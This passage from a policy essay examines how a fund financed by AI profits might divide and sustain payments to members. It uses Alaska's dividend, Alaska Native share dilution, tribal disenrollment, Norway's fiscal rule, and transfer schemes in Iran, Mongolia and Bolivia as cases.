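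Alaska's experience suggests that the effect is weak at the current payment. In most years since 2013, more people have left the state than moved there, and the number of dividend recipients has fallen. The dividend might have kept some people from leaving, but it hasn't attracted a large number of newcomers. Luo and Zhou report that Yonzan and colleagues found no sign that the dividend changed migration in its early years.

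*A Spatial Panel Analysis of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend's Role* found no conclusive link between the size of the dividend and moves between Alaskan boroughs from 2001 to 2023. This is weak evidence about newcomers to the state, since someone who moves from Anchorage to Fairbanks gets the same dividend in both places.

A much larger payment than Alaska's dividend would probably have more effect on migration. A $1,000 dividend gives a family of four $4,000 a year, which is hardly enough to justify moving to Alaska. If one state paid $12,000 per person, the same family would gain $48,000. A generous floor in one state would appeal mainly to people with low incomes, who would also add the most to its cost.

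### Voting to be diluted

Alaska Native corporations provide a more direct test of whether members will accept smaller shares so that others can join. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Indigenous peoples by transferring land and money to corporations owned by those peoples. Each Native person who enrolled received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and many also received shares in a village corporation. Anyone born after December 18, 1971 received shares only if a relative gave or left them some.

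The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 100-241* (1988) later stated that shareholders must be able to decide whether younger Natives should take part. Shareholders have been slow to agree, and Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) found that only about a dozen of some 200 corporations had issued new shares. These were six of the twelve regional corporations and about six of the more than 150 village corporations.

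Some shareholders had a lot to lose, such as owners of 100 shares in Afognak Native Corporation, who received about $20,000 a year. Gerad Godfrey, a former board member who was born in 1972 and inherited his shares, opposed admitting descendants mainly because it would dilute existing shares. He argued that the original shareholders had given up early dividends so the corporation could build the business that now funds its dividends. Cost also discourages small corporations, which must hire lawyers and actuaries before holding a vote.

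Bristol Bay Native Corporation (2024) reports that support among its shareholders for admitting descendants rose from 27% in 1984 to 47% in 1994 and 69% in 2014. But in 2014, 50% said their support depended on an assurance that dividends wouldn't suffer. Support reached 72% in a 2024 poll that also included descendants.

In October 2025 about 86% of the votes were in favour of opening enrollment to descendants, according to KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025). The new members get 20 shares each instead of 100, and their shares return to the corporation when they die.

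The corporation began with about 5,500 shareholders and 550,000 shares. If all of the about 12,000 eligible descendants joined, at 20 shares each, they would receive 240,000 more. Assuming every share earned the same dividend and total dividends didn't change, an owner of 100 shares would lose 30% of their dividends. If each descendant had received 100 shares, the loss would have been 69%. The corporation hopes to avoid any cut by increasing its profits.

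A vote to admit descendants can also benefit the voter's family. On these assumptions, a family with 100 original shares and three eligible descendants would end up with 160 shares and 11% more money than before. With only two, it would receive slightly less money than before. Shareholders were voting to share with their own children and grandchildren, and they may not be as willing to share with strangers.

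Bering Straits Native Corporation accepted more dilution. It began with 6,333 shareholders, according to its *Historical Spotlight* (2025). In its *Shareholder Resolution* (2025), the corporation proposed 50 shares for each descendant. It told voters that the number of shareholders, then almost 8,300, would probably triple within five years and that payments per share might fall. Shareholders approved the change, according to its *2025 Annual Meeting Election Results* (2025). If the forecast is right and total payments don't grow, each original share will pay about 57% less.

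Shareholders in general are less willing to accept dilution than these votes suggest, because boards usually hold a vote only after surveys show enough support. The votes do show that people will sometimes accept dilution for the sake of family and a shared culture, especially if newcomers receive less than existing shareholders. Other corporations have compromised differently. Sealaska gave its elders 100 extra non-voting shares, and Doyon gives children 30 shares at birth and 70 more at 18.

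### Residents, migrants and expelled members

Macau, the Chinese gambling centre, has paid its residents a yearly cash share since 2008. Permanent residents receive 10,000 patacas (about $1,250) and non-permanent residents 6,000. People can generally become permanent residents after seven years. Roughly 180,000 migrant workers, about a quarter of the people living there, get nothing, although many work in the casinos and hotels that help pay for the scheme.

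Until 2025, Macau's permanent residents could collect the money while living elsewhere. That year the city began requiring most recipients to have spent at least 183 days of the previous year there, with exceptions for people such as students abroad. The rule fits a payment to members of a community better than a payment to co-owners, because co-owners don't usually lose their shares by moving away.

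Existing members can also increase their payments by expelling people. Some Native American tribes divide casino income among their members, and federal courts have mostly left membership decisions to the tribes since *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978). In 2004 the Pechanga Band in California removed about 130 adults from its rolls, when members reportedly received more than $10,000 a month. Its leaders said they were enforcing ancestry rules, but many of the people they removed said the motive was money.

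David Wilkins and Shelly Hulse Wilkins describe in "Dismembered" (2017) how dozens of tribes have removed thousands of people from membership. Family feuds and elections play a part, as well as casino income. Casino income alone can't explain the removals, because most tribes with casinos haven't expelled members on this scale, and the Nooksack tribe in Washington removed about 300 people although it had little to share.

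The incentive to expel members grows with the size of the payment. Expelling a tenth of the members raises everyone else's equal share by 11%, which is $111 on a payment of $1,000 and more than $13,000 on a payment of $120,000. A floor creates an incentive to expel the poorest members in particular. In the village of ten, expelling the poorest person would save 8 coins, while expelling the richest would save none. A country that guarantees a high minimum income therefore has a reason to exclude poor people, and it should protect their membership by law before the payments become large.

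### A worldwide scheme

If everyone alive is a member, membership doesn't depend on where people live, and only births and deaths change the number of members. The United Nations expects the world's population to grow from about 8.3 billion now to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. That would reduce equal shares of a fixed sum by about 19%, or less than 0.4% a year. The payment of $30 per person from a firm earning 2% of gross world product would fall to about $24. Even modest growth in the world economy would make up for that.

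A global floor could become harder to finance because much of the population growth will be in Africa's poorest countries. If incomes there don't rise, the number of people below the floor will grow faster than the total population.

A worldwide scheme would also have to identify its members. Roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and they are disproportionately poor. Paying only people with documents would reduce the fund's costs but exclude many of those who need the money most.

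Voters would also be less likely to accept dilution on this scale. The Alaska Native shareholders who approved it were mostly sharing with relatives, whereas Americans who shared a national AI fund with the world would give up about 96% of their payment to strangers. A global fund that began with its own money would not require anyone to give up an existing payment.

### People who aren't born yet

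Future members can't vote on the payout rate, so present members can easily favour themselves. If the $7 trillion fund returns 4% a year and the population grows by 0.5% a year, a 5% payout gives each American $1,035 in the first year. Keeping the payment constant for later generations means paying out 3.5%, or $725. For the payment to keep up with incomes that grow by 1.5% a year, the payout rate has to be 2%, or $414.

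Which of these is fair depends on the reason for paying people. If everyone has an equal claim to what nobody made, as Steiner argued about natural resources, then people born later have the same claim, so the payment shouldn't shrink. A prioritarian who expects AI to make future generations much richer would spend more now. A sufficientarian would mainly make sure later generations also have enough.

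A scheme should also avoid giving out permanent shares on a single date. The 1971 settlement did this, and more than fifty years later the corporations were still deciding what to do about people born afterwards. Trump Accounts have a similar cutoff, since only children born from 2025 to 2028 get the government's grant. Plans for universal basic capital would face the same problem if people could leave their shares to heirs, because some children would inherit several shares and others none. A claim that ends at death, like the new Bristol Bay shares, leaves something for the next generation.

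These calculations assume that membership grows slowly. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021) that digital minds, if they ever existed and had moral claims, could be copied very quickly. If their number doubled every year and each had an equal share, everyone's payment would roughly halve every year. No plausible investment return could offset that, so the scheme would need a limit on copying or a different rule for copies.

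### Paying children

A fund can raise its payment to adults by leaving children out. If only the 265 million or so American adults shared the $350 billion, each would receive about $1,320 instead of $1,035. A couple without children would get $2,640 instead of $2,070, but a couple with two children would get $2,640 instead of $4,140.

The best reason to include children is that they are members too, and their needs cost money. Paying them can also reduce child poverty, as it has in Alaska. Alaska's dividend seems to have little effect on family size in the long run, so the fear that parents will have more children to collect the money is a weak reason to exclude children from a payment of that size.

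One could instead save each child's share until adulthood. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians holds children's casino payments in trust, which gives them a substantial sum as young adults but doesn't help their parents buy food or pay rent while the children are growing up. A scheme meant to provide a floor should therefore pay the parents now. If the aim is to give everyone a stake of their own, saving the money makes more sense, as long as the family can already meet the child's needs.

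## Whether the promise survives politics

Every payment worked out so far depends on future politicians continuing to make it. Suppose the village of ten invests 400 coins and divides the 20 coins it earns each year. A new council could spend the 400 coins. It could leave them invested but use 15 of the 20 coins to repair roads, which would cut each payment from 2 coins to half a coin. Or it could keep paying 2 coins but drop the rule that tied the payment to earnings, so nobody would know what to expect next year.

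The capital, the payment and the rule can each survive without the others. In Alaska the capital has grown, the payment has shrunk, and the rule remains in state law, but legislators ignore it. Norway has kept its capital and, with one revision, its rule, but it never had a personal payment.

### Alaska's dividend from 1982 to 2026

In 1976, Alaskans voted 75,588 to 38,518 to create the Permanent Fund. The constitutional amendment they approved doesn't mention a dividend, according to *Fiscal Policy* (Johnston 2026), a summary of a public forum in Anchorage. The legislature created the dividend by ordinary law, and the state first paid it in 1982, at $1,000 a person, or more than $3,300 in 2025 prices.

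For more than three decades, legislators provided whatever the formula required. They had good reason to be careful. In 1999 the state asked voters whether to use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, and 83% said no, even though the proposal was to pay dividends first.

Then the oil price collapsed. In 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, in line with the formula, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed all but $695.65 million. Each recipient got $1,022 instead of about $2,000. Peninsula Clarion's *Governor limits PFD payouts to $1,000* reports Walker's warning that the fund would otherwise run out in four years. That can only have been true of the earnings reserve, because the constitution protected the principal. An override required the votes of three-quarters of all legislators, and they never held a vote.

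One serving legislator and two former ones sued. The constitution sends the fund's income to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that this allowed the legislature to commit the income to dividends permanently, so that it could not be vetoed each year. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted legislators to weigh every programme against the others each year. The court found that the 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund but not the income the fund earns, so the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

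The court also pointed out that the legislature had approved the transfer every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this problem. The payment had seemed automatic only because nobody in power had tried to stop it for 34 years.

Fortune (2023) reports that after the ruling, legislators began spending the fund's earnings on government. In 2018 they set the percentage limit on the yearly draw but didn't repeal the dividend formula, so two laws now govern the same money. In 2026 the formula would have paid about $3,800 to each of roughly 620,000 people. That comes to about $2.4 billion, or nearly 60% of the $4.0 billion draw.

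Walker did not win a second term in 2018. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, had promised to pay the full formula amount, but in 2019 Alaskans received $1,606. The constitution lets a governor reduce spending but not increase it, so Walker could halve the dividend alone, while Dunleavy needed the legislature's agreement to restore it.

| Year | Dividend paid | Under the formula | Share of formula paid |
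|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 | 100% |
| 2016 | $1,022 | About $2,000 | 51% |
| 2019 | $1,606 | About $2,910 | 55% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | About $3,800 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | About $3,800 | 32% |

The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to *Alaska Legislature Adjourns After Passing Tight Budget And $1,000 PFD* (Sorrell, 2025). For 2026, Dunleavy proposed a dividend of more than $3,600. Legislators from both parties called that unrealistic and expected about $1,000 (KOTZ, 2026). The budget that reached the House floor included a dividend of roughly $3,800, which the House cut to $1,500 (KMXT, 2026). The final payment was $1,200, made up of a $1,000 dividend and $200 in energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

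The Alaska reporter James Brooks notes that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. People received $3,284 in 2022 (including energy relief), $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Recipients can guess from the electoral calendar whether the next payment will rise or fall, but not by how much.

### Why protected capital didn't protect the payment

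Alaska's politicians can cut the fund's dividend by budgeting less for it, but they can't spend the principal without changing the constitution, which takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers and a popular vote. If they can't agree on an amount for the dividend, there is none that year, so its supporters have to get it approved every year.

Protecting the principal may even have made the dividend more vulnerable. When oil revenue fell, the state could raise taxes, cut services, or keep more of the fund's earnings. A new tax requires a new law and creates opponents. Cutting each person's dividend by $1,000 frees about $620 million without a new tax or a withdrawal from the principal.

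The fund meanwhile grew from about $52 billion at the time of the veto to $91.9 billion in June 2026. The money Walker vetoed stayed in the fund, and Angela Rodell, who then ran the fund's management corporation, told the Anchorage forum that the state never explained to people what that money was for. She thinks the state should have tied it to something specific, such as schools.

Some legislators want to write the dividend into the constitution. Dunleavy proposed an amendment in January 2026 that would have merged the fund's two accounts, capped the yearly draw at 5% and included a new dividend formula, according to KTOO's *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula and other pieces* (2026). Half of each draw would have gone to dividends from 2028, according to the Office of the Governor of Alaska. Half of the present draw would pay each recipient about $3,200. Dunleavy also proposed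 temporary taxes worth more than $900 million a year. Will Stapp, a Republican legislator, said at the forum that even colleagues who campaign for the full dividend hated the taxes.

The two-thirds requirement now works against the dividend. Larry Persily, a journalist who has long covered Alaska's finances, told the forum that legislators disagree about whether to guarantee a dividend, and each side will block any amendment that goes against its position. A plan to merge the two accounts has come within one vote of going to the public.

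In *The fiscal amendment* (2026), Keithley, the campaigner whose figures on investment income appeared earlier, opposes merging the accounts without other changes. With a single account, the state could keep drawing money after the earnings ran out by spending what is now protected principal. His concern is reasonable, because a 5% draw isn't always safe. Robert Myers, a state senator, cited figures from the fund's consultant showing that such a draw would have exceeded the fund's earnings after inflation in 14 of 30 five-year periods. But keeping two accounts doesn't protect the dividend either, since legislators would probably cut it first if the reserve ran low.

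### An offer to end the dividend

Walker ran for governor again in 2026 with a proposal to pay every eligible Alaskan $10,000 and then end the dividend. According to the Wrangell Sentinel's *Walker’s $10K final PFD a plausible political proposal*, people applying for the next dividend would say whether they wanted the payout, and if most did, Walker would ask the legislature to change the law.

The payout would cost about $6.5 billion. *A PFD proposal, not a mandate* (Walker and Hoffbeck, 2026) puts this at 7.5% of the fund and argues that normal market growth would make up for it. The state could then spend each year's entire draw on public services, without an annual fight over dividends.

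A $10,000 payout equals ten years of dividends at the current rate, but less than three at the formula rate. The state would stop paying about $620 million a year in dividends, but the fund would be $6.5 billion smaller, which would eventually lower a 5% draw by $325 million and leave a net gain of only about $300 million a year. The money would also have to come from the earnings reserve. If the reserve had $10.6 billion to spend, the payout would leave about $4 billion, enough for roughly one more year of draws without new earnings.

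Future residents would have no say and receive nothing. The Wrangell Sentinel objects that the state would be paying people who happened to live there in one year, even if they left the next. As in the 1971 settlement with Alaska Natives, eligibility would depend on being a member on one date.

The election didn't settle whether Alaskans would accept the offer. Walker was not among the four candidates in November. Bickerton (2026) reports in *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff* that Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, won with 50.8% of the vote against three Republicans. Voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war with Iran, so it's hard to infer their views on the dividend from the result.

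Kreiss-Tomkins plans to seek a constitutional amendment on the fund. According to Keithley, Kreiss-Tomkins would consider protecting the dividend as part of a compromise that also rewrites the formula and raises new revenue. In 2022, as a legislator, Kreiss-Tomkins proposed requiring the legislature to pay dividends under a formula set by ordinary law. That would have made the formula harder to ignore, but a majority could still have changed it. Keithley, a leading defender of the dividend, would rather put a fixed half of the draw into the constitution. He calculates that this would pay an average of 29% less than the current formula from fiscal years 2028 to 2036, but he is willing to accept a smaller dividend to make it more secure.

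### How Norway's rule has lasted

Norway's government set out its fiscal rule in a white paper in 2001, and a broad majority in parliament supported it. The rule is not in the constitution or in an ordinary law. Under the law on the oil fund, the fund's money can only go into the state budget, and parliament must approve each transfer. An ordinary majority could therefore vote to spend far more than 3%.

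The rule has nevertheless held up. Governments went over the limit after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the pandemic, as the rule allows in bad years, and then came back under it. The Progress Party spent years arguing for more use of oil money but largely followed the rule in government from 2013 to 2020.

One reason is that the rule hasn't required much sacrifice. The fund was worth about NOK 7,500 billion at the start of 2017, so lowering the guideline from 4% to 3% reduced what a government could spend in a normal year from NOK 300 billion to 225 billion. Norway had used only 2.7% the year before, so no government had to cut a programme to comply. The fund then tripled. By June 2026, 3% of it was NOK 680 billion, more than twice what the old 4% had allowed in 2017, before adjusting for inflation.

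Bilanz's *Norwegens Fonds verdoppelt Wert* (2026) reports that the value of Norway's fund doubled in four years. If a government spends the same percentage of a fund each year while its value doubles, its spending doubles too. The government could also increase spending by 50% and truthfully say it is using a smaller share of the fund. The Norwegian government requested NOK 608.4 billion for 2027, which is NOK 29 billion more than planned for 2026 but only about 2.8% of the fund's value in September.

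Most of that money pays for things a government can't easily cut, such as hospital staff and pensions. A percentage limit doesn't prevent a country from making commitments in a boom that it can't afford after a crash.

Digi.no's *Tangen* (2026) reports that Nicolai Tangen, the head of the fund, warned an audience at a political festival in August 2026 to prepare for a steep fall in the fund's value or, at worst, the loss of all of it. He recalled that shares fell by 80% in the crash that began in 1929, and said that no country has ever held on to so large a fortune. The next day the fund announced a return of NOK 1,753 billion for the first half of the year, its highest ever in kroner, with large gains from AI companies. Tangen also said that a fall in those companies' shares would hit the fund very hard.

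*Chok i Norge* (Hartung, 2026) restates his warning as a risk that the fund could run out of money. A total loss is hard to imagine for a fund that owns small parts of thousands of companies, but a fall like the one after 1929 would still leave a large gap in the budget. About 72% of the fund is in shares. If they lost 80% of their value and the rest held steady, the fund would shrink by 58%, to about NOK 9,300 billion, and 3% of that is NOK 280 billion. With the extra spending agreed in November, Norway plans to use about NOK 616 billion in 2027, so the gap would be NOK 336 billion, or about 16% of a budget the size of 2026's.

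Under the rule, governments should spread such an adjustment over several years. No Norwegian government has yet had to make one on that scale, so Norway's discipline has been tested much less severely than Alaska's.

### Do universal payments keep more support?

Many people believe that a payment to everyone is politically safer than one only for the poor, because more voters would lose money if it were cut. The Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme made the best-known version of this argument in "The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality" (1998). They compared the welfare systems of 18 rich countries and the effect on household incomes in 11 of them, mostly in the mid-1980s. Countries that concentrated benefits on the poor, such as Australia, reduced inequality less than countries such as Sweden that paid benefits to nearly everybody.

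Their explanation is that the amount reaching the poor depends on both the size of the budget and how the government divides it. If the village's voters will provide only 20 coins for a scheme that helps the four poorest, those four receive 20 coins. If the voters will provide 80 coins for a scheme that pays everyone, the four poorest receive 32, before subtracting any tax they pay towards it.

But Korpi and Palme argued that a flat, equal payment is too small to matter to people with good incomes, who then buy private insurance and lose interest in the public scheme. The systems that did best in their study combined a basic benefit for everyone with insurance that replaced part of each person's previous earnings. Swedish engineers, for example, supported the system because their sick pay was based on their salaries. Norway's National Insurance works in a similar way, but Alaska's dividend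 pays everyone the same amount.

Later researchers found a weaker pattern. Lane Kenworthy extended the data in "Progress for the Poor" (2011) and found that the link between universal benefits and greater redistribution had largely disappeared by the 2000s. Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist (2013) studied more countries and found that targeting tended to go with more redistribution, especially where governments also spent a lot.

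David Brady and Amie Bostic tested several parts of the argument separately in "Paradoxes of Social Policy" (2015). Poverty was lower in countries with more universal benefits, as Korpi and Palme would expect, and people were less supportive of redistribution where benefits went mainly to the poor. But people in countries with universal benefits weren't more supportive of it, and targeting wasn't associated with smaller welfare budgets, so the findings didn't support two steps in the original explanation. Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël defended Korpi and Palme in 2018 with a new measure of universalism, based on how little a country relies on income tests and private spending. By that measure, universal welfare states still redistributed more.

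The results depend a good deal on how researchers define universal and targeted benefits. They also come from a few dozen countries that differ in many other ways. Sweden has strong unions as well as universal benefits, for example, and either could explain its low inequality.

American benefit programs have a mixed record of surviving politics. Congress abolished the main cash benefit for poor families in 1996, but Medicaid, which provides health coverage mainly to people on low incomes, has grown enormously since it began in 1965. In 2021 the federal government sent monthly payments to the families of more than 60 million children. Nearly all families with children qualified, but Congress let the payments lapse after six months.

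The argument also needs some adjustment for a fund. Korpi and Palme were explaining why voters agree to pay higher taxes, but a fund's value and payout rate largely determine how much it can spend. Universal payments could still help when legislators divide the payout between cheques and other uses.

Alaska's legislators have cut the dividend by more than two-thirds at that stage, even though most of their voters receive it. Part of the reason is that the alternative was an income tax. High earners lose less from a dividend cut than from an income tax, so they have less interest in keeping the dividend than other residents who receive the same payment.

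Alaska's House Bill 209 would have gone further, with a fixed dividend of $1,000 and nothing for single people with incomes over $50,000 or married couples over $100,000, according to Must Read Alaska (2025), a conservative site. The site complained that this would turn a share of the state's oil wealth into a welfare payment. The bill would have been a good test of Korpi and Palme's argument, since people above the limit would no longer have had a reason to defend the dividend. It would also have created an odd incentive, because a one-dollar raise could cost someone $1,000.

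### Iran, Mongolia and Bolivia

In December 2010, Iran began paying households 455,000 rials a month for each member, then worth about $45, to compensate them for increases in the very low prices of fuel, bread and electricity. More than 70 million people, nearly everyone in the country, received the money. The payments were equal, like Alaska's, but on a far larger scale, and they made up a large part of a poor family's income.

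Iran's government fixed the payment in rials and didn't raise it. Inflation of 25% halves the value of such a payment in about three years, and Iran's inflation was often higher. By 2021 the payment bought roughly a tenth of what it had at the start, without any politician having to announce a cut. In 2022 the government introduced larger payments that depended on income, with more for the poorest three-tenths of the population and nothing for the richest tenth.

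Sanctions and the scheme's cost made matters worse. The higher energy prices never raised enough to cover the payments, so the government had to make up the difference with other public money. A payment linked to energy prices would have kept up better with inflation, but it would have cost the government more when it was short of money.

In Mongolia's 2008 election, the two main parties competed to promise each citizen a share of the country's mineral wealth, one offering 1 million tugriks and the other 1.5 million. After the election they set up a Human Development Fund, and by 2011 it was paying every citizen 21,000 tugriks a month, about $17. But Oyu Tolgoi, the huge copper mine that was supposed to fund the payments, didn't export any copper until 2013. The government relied on borrowing and advance payments from mining companies, and the extra spending added to inflation. The government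 stopped the universal payments in 2012.

Mongolia also gave citizens shares in a state coal company, but for years they could not sell them on a market or rely on them for income. A monthly payment for children replaced the payments to everyone and has lasted longer, although the government temporarily restricted it to poorer families when it needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund.

Bolivia's old-age payment has survived several changes of government. When the state partly privatised its large companies in the 1990s, it kept some of the shares for the public and used the income to pay people aged 65 and over. The first payment, in 1997, was $248. A new government suspended the payment the next year and later introduced a much smaller one. Another government then restored the original. Only people who had been adults at the end of 1995 could qualify, so the scheme would have ended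 when the last of them died.

President Evo Morales replaced it in 2008 with the Renta Dignidad, or Dignity Pension, which pays all residents aged 60 and over, and pays more to those with no other pension. Part of a tax on oil and gas and income from public companies pay for it. The constitution that Bolivians approved in 2009 says the state will provide a lifelong old-age income, in accordance with the law, but gives no amount. Later governments have raised the payment several times, but it isn't indexed, and inflation of about 20% in 2025 reduced its value, as it did in Iran.

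The Renta Dignidad is a modest floor for one age group. Most people can expect to receive it one day, and many younger people have a parent who already does, so it may have wider support than its number of recipients suggests. Old people also can't easily replace the money by working, so it doesn't attract the usual complaint that it pays people for doing nothing.

Payments to older people aren't always safe. Alaska used to pay many of its older residents a monthly "longevity bonus", which state law also required. Governor Frank Murkowski vetoed the money in 2003. Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto, for reasons similar to those it gave eleven years later in its ruling on the dividend.

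| Scheme | Division rule | Main protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | Equal share | Formula in ordinary law | Capital grew; payment fell to about a third of the formula amount |
| Norway's welfare state | Floors, earnings-related and universal benefits | Benefit laws and other taxes | Fund and benefits both survived |
| Iran's transfers | Equal payment, fixed in rials | None against inflation | Lost about nine-tenths of its value by 2021 |
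| Mongolia's payments | Equal share | A law, but little revenue behind it | Ended in 2012 |
| Bolivia's old-age payment | Universal floor from age 60 | Share of a gas tax; constitutional promise | Lasted and grew |

### Which protections mattered

A constitution protects what it specifies. Alaska's protects the principal of its Permanent Fund, and governments have not spent it for 50 years. Bolivia's guarantees an old-age income but doesn't set the amount, so a government could comply by paying very little. New Mexico's sets the percentage that its land fund pays out each year, mostly to schools. In 2022 voters raised the annual payout by 1.25% of the fund, with much of the increase going to early childhood education. The increase stops automatically if the fund falls below $17 billion. Of the three constitutions, New Mexico's does the most to protect both the payment and the capital, though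 voters were still able to change it.

Even that gives nobody a personal payment. Texas and Wyoming don't send residents cheques from their funds. Rodell told the forum that Wyoming doesn't have Alaska's annual fights, which Johnston traces to Alaska's separate earnings reserve. The other three states' funds don't have one. Wyoming's budget may be less contested, but that doesn't show poor people there are better off.

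A formula is automatic only if the money goes out without a new decision. Alaska's wasn't automatic, because people who want a dividend have to win a vote for it. In Norway, someone who meets the conditions for a disability benefit has a legal right to it, and the state has to pay until parliament changes the law, so it is the politicians who want a cut who have to win a vote. Parliament does sometimes change the law. In 2018, when the oil fund had never been larger, it shortened the period for which most people could receive a benefit during treatment and retraining.

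The Sanders bill would let Congress release the AI fund's money through either a yearly law or a permanent one. With a permanent law, payments would continue when Congress was deadlocked, but a later Congress could still repeal it. OpenAI's abandoned profit cap suggests that any promise is weak if the people who gain from breaking it can change its terms.

Automatic increases also help a payment keep its value. Norway calculates many National Insurance benefits from a basic amount that rises with wages every year. Its universal child benefit, though backed by the same oil fund, had no such link. Parliament left it at NOK 970 a month from 1996 to 2019, by which time it had lost more than a third of its purchasing power.

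Other tax revenue probably explains much of the difference between Norway and Alaska. When Norway's fund falls, nearly three-quarters of the budget still comes from elsewhere. Alaska's fund provides a projected 59% of the money that legislators can spend freely, according to the Alaska Legislature's *The Impact of Constitutionalizing the POMV and Capping the Draw*. The state has no income tax or statewide sales tax, so almost every dollar paid in dividends could otherwise have gone to public services such as schools and prisons.

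Visible personal payments attract defenders. Stapp voted to cut the 2027 budget's dividend to $1,500, the most he thought the state could afford, and showed the forum some of the furious messages he received. He still wants to keep the dividend because he thinks it makes legislators justify their spending to people who would otherwise get the money. Without the dividend, Alaska might have spent much more of the fund's earnings on government long before 2016.

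Visible payments also encourage politicians to promise more than their rivals, as in Mongolia in 2008, and voters may prefer a large cheque now to a fund that lasts. People notice a smaller cheque much more easily than they see where the money went. Another constituent asked Stapp why the local elementary school was closing if the legislature had taken the dividend to pay for education.

### What so few cases can show

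Giving everyone equal payments doesn't guarantee that governments will maintain them. Governments in Alaska, Iran and Mongolia all cut such payments or let them shrink within two to thirty-four years of starting them. Alaska also shows that locking up the capital isn't enough to protect the payments. A few cases can support both conclusions, because one clear failure refutes a claim that something always works.

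It is much harder to say whether floors last longer than equal shares. Norway has a floor, but it is also rich, collects high taxes and had a strong welfare state before it had a fund. Iran had sanctions and very high inflation, which would have damaged a floor fixed in rials as badly as an equal share. Five countries aren't enough to separate the effect of the division rule from the effects of these other differences. The protections also tend to occur together. For example, the country with the best-protected benefits also has the most other revenue.

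Comparisons within a single country avoid some of this. In Norway, the benefits that provide a floor were linked to wages and kept their value, while the universal child benefit wasn't linked and didn't. Indexing explains this difference better than the choice between a floor and an equal share does, since parliament could have linked the child benefit to wages too. In Alaska, a veto ended the bonus for older people and halved the equal dividend, and neither was legally protected from it. These comparisons suggest that legal form mattered more than who received the money, though they involve only four payments.

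The most useful case would be a place that pays an equal dividend, guarantees it a fixed share of the payout in the constitution, and collects enough tax to pay for its services. None of these five countries has tried that. Alaska would come close if Kreiss-Tomkins got a guaranteed dividend and a new broad-based tax through the legislature and voters ratified the amendment.
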